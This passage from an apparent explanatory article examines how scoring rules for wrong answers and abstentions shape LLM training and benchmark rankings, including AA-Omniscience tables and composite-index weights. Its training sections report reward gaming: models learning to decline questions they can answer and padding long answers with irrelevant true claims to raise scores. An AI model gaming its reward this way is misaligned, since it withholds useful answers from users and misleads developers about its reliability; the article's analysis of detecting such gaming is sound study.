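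The team blames this on the program's failure to recognize answers that are partly correct or differently worded. If a grader rejects a share $r$ of correct answers, the confidence a model needs for answering to be worthwhile rises from $t$ to $t/(1-r)$. Rejecting a quarter of them raises a threshold of 0.75 to 1, so no answer is worth giving. A grading fault that would only lower a published score can therefore train a model to stop answering.

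To fix this, Che and colleagues remove the option to decline during training. The model answers every question, and the reward is 2 marks for a correct answer plus a Brier score for its confidence. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, this gave 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The marks for correctness are essential because the Brier score alone gives full marks to a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Without them, training would reward a model for getting worse at hard questions.

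*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information and lets them decline to answer. It lowers the reward for declining on questions the model can usually answer, and deducts a further amount from that reward to counter collapse.

### Training the model or training a selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compares training a model to decide when to decline with training a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to release. Its reward for a threshold $\tau$ is $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for an error and 0 for an abstention. At $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores $-0.85$. Dividing these rewards by $1-\tau$ gives the familiar 1 for a correct answer and $-L$ for an error, with $L = \tau/(1-\tau)$, so the best policy is the same under both scoring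 rules.

They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions with four versions of reinforcement learning, three runs each. Each prompt included a threshold of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9 in training and 0.65 or 0.85 in testing. One baseline was the untrained model with the threshold in its prompt. Another was a filter like Moon's, which released an answer only if the model's adjusted confidence in it was above $\tau$. The selector learned to recognize correct answers from 8,000 graded examples.

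The table shows averages over the two test thresholds. The score is the average reward per question, and NQ-Open is a set of questions that none of the methods used in training.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage (%) | Wrong among answered (%) | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, untrained | −0.141 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward ignores τ | −0.027 | 46.3 | 31.0 | −0.077 |
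| Reinforcement learning, best version | 0.009 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −0.023 |
| Filter | 0.024 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.031 |
| Selector | 0.042 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −0.012 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors, and its score was higher by a statistically significant margin. On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than a model that always declines to answer would. All four versions of reinforcement learning scored well above the prompt alone, but the differences between them were inconclusive. The comparison slightly favors the selector because it learned from 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement learning run used 504.

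Reinforcement learning also failed to make the model follow the threshold. Raising $\tau$ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in the best version and by 2.2 points in the version whose reward ignored $\tau$. This may be because the algorithm compares eight sampled replies to each question. If all eight are answers, a correct one earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one at any threshold, so $\tau$ makes no difference to the comparison. If all eight are abstentions, they all earn 0. The model can therefore learn what the threshold means only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

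Terven and colleagues graded replies by exact match with a list of accepted answers. They reviewed 150 replies and found 40 that had been marked as errors but were correct. They had drawn the sample from groups defined by the automatic grade and the filters' decisions, so this count can't be used to estimate how often the grading was wrong overall. Correcting the reviewed grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

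### Detecting gaming during training

The average reward can rise even during a collapse, as in the example above. Developers should therefore record correct, wrong and declined answers separately, starting with the first few training steps. Questions that the model answered correctly before training are especially useful to track. If coverage on these questions falls, requiring the model to answer them shows whether it has been declining questions it can still get right.

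High abstention can be temporary. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but 10% by step 300. The share of groups that contain both answers and abstentions can show whether a model is still getting a training signal about when to answer.

For long answers, developers should track the number of supported and unsupported claims along with the win rate against the original model. In the Meta team's experiment, the win rate revealed padding that had improved the claim counts. A filter such as Core can remove repeated and obvious claims, but it would probably keep specific facts about immigration law, so someone also needs to read the answers with the highest rewards.

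A grader that was not used in training can show whether a model has merely adapted to the one that was. TruthRL's net score on CRAG was between 35.6 and 39.7 with three different judges, while the untrained model's was between 1.9 and 6.5. However, a second grader helps only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. The Meta team used different versions of VeriScore for training and evaluation, but both give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question.

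## How the choice of score changes which models look most truthful

A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking, as it did in the earlier comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. Another test, comparing o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, had the same result and also measured how much the ranking depended on the prompt.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues first gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the SimpleQA questions without stating a scoring rule. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%.

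| Score | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% | o4-mini |
| Accuracy when attempted | 43% | 21% | GPT-5-mini |
| F-score | 0.23 | 0.21 | GPT-5-mini |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 | GPT-5-mini |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 97% | GPT-5-mini |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives 4.6 more right answers than GPT-5-mini and 56.0 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one mark, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08, marks. o4-mini is the better choice only for a user who would accept an answer with a one-in-thirteen chance of being right.

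Even o4-mini's lead in accuracy depended on the prompt, because it came only from guessing more often than GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess and that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100 than before and got about 6 more right, so only about 9% of its extra answers were correct. o4-mini's results hardly changed because it had already been guessing under the original prompt.

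The prompt also affected the ranking of the four larger models in the open-rubric experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four. It ranked second on net score when the prompt stated no rule but last when the prompt stated one, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 improved more.

### Three scores from one benchmark

AA-Omniscience publishes accuracy, net score and hallucination rate for every model, so readers can compare how each score ranks the models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues describe an automated system based on GPT-5 that wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Models answer without web access. They are told that it is better to admit they don't know than to give a wrong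 answer, but the prompt doesn't state a penalty or threshold.

The table shows the leader on each score at four points in the benchmark's first year or so. The December results come from version 1.1, which has different questions.

| Date | Net score | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8) | Grok 4 (39%) | Claude 4.5 Haiku (26%) |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Grok 4.20 (17%) |
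| About September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (44) | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon (4%) |

A different model leads each of the first three rows. At the launch, Jackson and colleagues attributed Anthropic's first place on net score to a low hallucination rate, and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy. Each of the three companies could have advertised its model by quoting the score that favored it.

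Some reports misstate the hallucination rate's denominator. For example, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in early 2026. If that were a share of all answers, at most 12% of them could have been right, but its accuracy was 54%.

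### Calculating the number of wrong answers

A reader can recover the share of wrong answers $W$ from the accuracy $A$ and the hallucination rate $H$:

$$W = H\,(1-A)$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 0.88 × 0.46, or about 40% of all questions. The table gives the same figure for nine models tested on the original questions. Its first two columns come from Artificial Analysis' published results, and the others are calculated from them. The last column is an average of accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate, with twice as much weight on accuracy.

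| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Net score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 72.6 | 24 | 43 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 22 | 43 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 88 | 40 | 14 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 85 | 42 | 9 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 58 | 33 | 10 | 43 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 | 32 |
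| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 5 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 | 35 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

The published percentages are whole numbers for most models, so the net scores calculated from them can be off by about a point. Gemini 3 Pro's published net score, for example, is 13.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy but differ by 10 points on net score. Claude 4.5 Haiku beats GPT-5 on net score, although it gives fewer than half as many right answers. Haiku's lead depends on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a mark instead of a full one, in which case GPT-5 would score 14 and Haiku 5.

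### When two models change places

Early in 2026, VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led on net score with 13, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 10. Gemini gave 11 more right answers per 100 questions and about 7.4 more wrong ones, so the two would tie if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost about 1.5. Because these figures are rounded, the penalty at which they tie could be anywhere between about 1.2 and 1.9.

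Claude's score overtakes Gemini's as the penalty rises, but only after falling below zero at a penalty of about 1.3. At a penalty of 2, Claude scores −23 and Gemini −27, so a user would do better using neither. The more cautious of two models is the best choice at some penalty only if its accuracy when attempted is higher. These two were almost equal on that measure, at about 57%, so there was little or no range of penalties at which Claude was the best option.

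Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured so far, but also a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Fable 5. The two models' net scores were almost equal because Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and the net score uses a penalty of $L = 1$.

| Penalty L | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
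| 0 | **67** | 65 |
| 0.5 | **55** | 54 |
| 1 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 20 | **21** |
| 3 | −4 | −1 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice at penalties below 1, and Fable 5 is better between 1 and nearly 3. Above that, both score worse than a model that always declines to answer. The net scores alone don't show that the update changed anything.

Other updates improve a model at every penalty. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy 4 points higher for Astra. Combined with Astra's net score of 44, these figures imply that Astra answered about 63% of questions right and 19% wrong, and Sol about 59% right and 38% wrong. Since Astra gives more right answers and about half as many wrong ones, no penalty would put Sol ahead.

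Accuracy can also fail to show a large improvement. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro with an accuracy of 55%, one point below its listing for Gemini 3 Pro at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score of 33 means it got about 22% wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro still had a hallucination rate of 88%, it got about 39% wrong, and any penalty above 0.06 for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

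One score can also improve while another gets worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. A report could accurately describe Opus 5 as more reliable or more prone to hallucinate, depending on which score it used.

### Low hallucination rates in small and large models

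In the summer of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. As its name indicates, it has about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy generally rises with size among models with public parameter counts, so MiniCPM5-1B probably knew few of the answers. It came first because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. If it got 4% right, for example, it would have got about 1% wrong, declined almost all of the other 95%, and had a net score of 3.

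Such a model might be useful in a system that passes declined questions to a search engine or a larger model. Someone who needs answers from the model itself would find it almost useless, and its hallucination rate does not show this.

A model that answers many questions correctly can also have a low rate. In the version 1.1 results that Artificial Analysis published in December, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3-1.7B was third, at 8%. The rate alone does not show whether the Gemini models answered more questions correctly than LFM3, but it limits how many errors they can have made. A model with a 4% rate is wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, and reaches that limit only if it gets none right.

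The other published results also imply that the Gemini models' accuracy was at most about 65%. Three versions of Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places on net score, with 67, 65 and 64, so neither Gemini model scored above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 requires an accuracy of about 65%. The table compares three possible accuracies with Fable 5.2's best result, which was 79% right and about 12% wrong.

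| Gemini 4 accuracy, if | Wrong answers (%) | Net score | Penalty at which it ties with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.4 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 48 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 27 | 5.3 |

Fable 5.2's score stays above zero up to a penalty of about 6.6. In all three cases, the Gemini model overtakes it at a lower penalty, while both scores are still positive. The choice between them therefore depends on the use, unlike the choice between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who checks every answer, and the Gemini model is better for someone for whom an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

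### Composite indexes

Many readers see none of these scores, only an overall index of model ability that includes them. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has used AA-Omniscience with three sets of weights during 2026:

| Version | Accuracy | One minus hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, early 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1, June | 8% | 4% |
| 5.0.1, current | 10% | 5% |

VentureBeat reported the first set, Artificial Analysis (2026) the second, and the Artificial Analysis methodology lists the third. The change from equal weights to two-to-one mattered because, under the first set, a model that declined every question would have earned 6.25 points from AA-Omniscience, more than Gemini 3 Pro (4.1) or Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3). With the current weights, declining everything would earn 5.0, while Gemini 3 Pro would earn 6.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 would earn 6.4.

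Claude is ahead of Gemini under both sets of weights, although Gemini has the higher net score. Gemini would come out ahead only if accuracy had at least about 73% of the combined weight. GPT-5 would still score slightly lower than a model that always declines.

A penalty for wrong answers sets the same threshold for answering for every model, but the composite's threshold varies from model to model. Let accuracy have weight $a$ and one minus the hallucination rate have weight $b$, and suppose a model answers one more of the $n$ questions instead of declining it.

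- If the answer is wrong, the hallucination rate rises by $1/[n(1-A)]$.
- If the answer is right, accuracy rises by $1/n$. But there is now one fewer reply that is not correct, so the existing errors make up a larger share of those replies, and the hallucination rate rises by about $H/[n(1-A)]$.

Weighing these changes by the probability $p$ that the answer is right shows that answering raises the composite only if

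$$p > \frac{b}{a(1-A) + b(1-H)}$$

With the current weights, this gives the following thresholds:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 58 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 51 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 88 | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 57 | more than 100% |

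The last row means that Fable 5.2 would lower its composite score by answering another question, even if its answer were certain to be right. Suppose it gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 90. It earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in all. If it instead answered 30 of the declined questions correctly, it would have 820 right and still 120 wrong, and would earn 8.20 and 1.67 points, or 9.87 in all. Its accuracy and net score would each rise by 3 percentage points, but its contribution to the index would fall.

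The loss is less than 0.2 points on the overall index, and correcting an existing error would still raise the score. But the problem gets worse as models improve, because the hallucination rate's denominator shrinks. With the current weights, the problem occurs whenever the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions the model did not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis could avoid this by replacing the hallucination rate with the error share, which has a fixed denominator. Weighting accuracy at 10% and one minus the error share at 5% would rank models in the same order as deducting half a mark for each wrong answer. Every model would then have the same threshold for answering, a one-in-three chance of being right, and the penalty would match the reduced one that Jackson and colleagues suggest.

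Composite indices for different professions can use different measures from the same benchmark. In Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience makes up 5% of the finance index, while business knowledge on AA-Omniscience makes up 30% of the strategy and operations index. A model that guesses often could score well on the knowledge measure and poorly on the hallucination measure.

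### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Across the nine models in the earlier table, the rank correlation between accuracy and net score is about 0.88. The correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate, with the lowest rate ranked first, is about −0.57, so models with higher accuracy tend to rank worse on hallucination. The correlation between net score and hallucination rate is about −0.22.

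Nine models from three companies plus xAI are too few to establish a general pattern, and they are not a random sample. Accuracy in this group ranges from 16% to 67%, a much wider range than that of the error share. Differences in knowledge therefore dominate both rankings, which explains the high correlation between accuracy and net score. Customers usually choose between models of similar ability, and a difference in abstention can easily reverse the order of such models.

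Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991, across 86 models, between net scores on the benchmark's public and private questions. This is good evidence that the public questions are representative, but it is not evidence about whether accuracy and net score agree.

The ranking also depends on the subject of the questions. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital and a law firm could therefore want different models even if they agreed on the penalty for wrong answers.

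### Recomputing a published ranking

To rank models at a penalty of their own choosing, readers need each model's accuracy $A$ and share of wrong answers $W$. The score at penalty $L$ is then $A - LW$. If a developer doesn't publish $W$, any one of these figures is enough to calculate it, with all of them written as fractions:

| Figure published with accuracy | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
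| Coverage $c$ | $c - A$ |
| Accuracy when attempted $a$ | $A/a - A$ |
| Hallucination rate $H$ | $H(1-A)$ |
| Net score $N$ | $A - N$ |
| F-score $F$ | $2A/F - 1 - A$ |

The abstention rate is one minus coverage. If a developer publishes the net score $N$ and the hallucination rate $H$ but not the accuracy $A$, then $A = (N+H)/(1+H)$. The figures for GPT-6 Astra above use this formula. A net score, an F-score or a composite alone is not enough to calculate accuracy.

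Partially correct answers complicate the first two rows. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the AA-Omniscience questions and got 67.2% of all questions right, which would leave 26.2% wrong, but its hallucination rate implies that 23.8% were wrong. The other 2.4% are presumably partially correct answers, which count as attempts but not as errors. Readers therefore need to know how many answers were partially correct and whether the score treats them as errors.

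Scores are also comparable only if the models answered the same questions under the same conditions. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had mastered and the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the gap between Fable 5.2's 67 and Fable 5.1's 43 doesn't measure the improvement between them. The grader has changed as well, from a Gemini model at launch to GPT-5.6 Luna.

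A score published under one model's name may also include answers from another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested Fable 5, a safety mechanism passed some questions to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the index, mostly on scientific questions from benchmarks including AA-Omniscience. Readers need to know about any such fallback and how much reasoning effort the evaluator allowed.

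Readers can also use the formulas to find mistakes. An early-2026 version of the AA-Omniscience page listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, compared with 48% at the launch. With its launch accuracy of 36%, a rate of zero would have given it a net score of 36, higher than the 33 listed for the leader. For Opus 5, a later version of the page by Jackson and colleagues listed an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply a hallucination rate of about 62%. The Decoder reported 50%. The figures may come from different effort settings, but combining the 61% accuracy with the 50% hallucination rate would give an unpublished net score of about 41.
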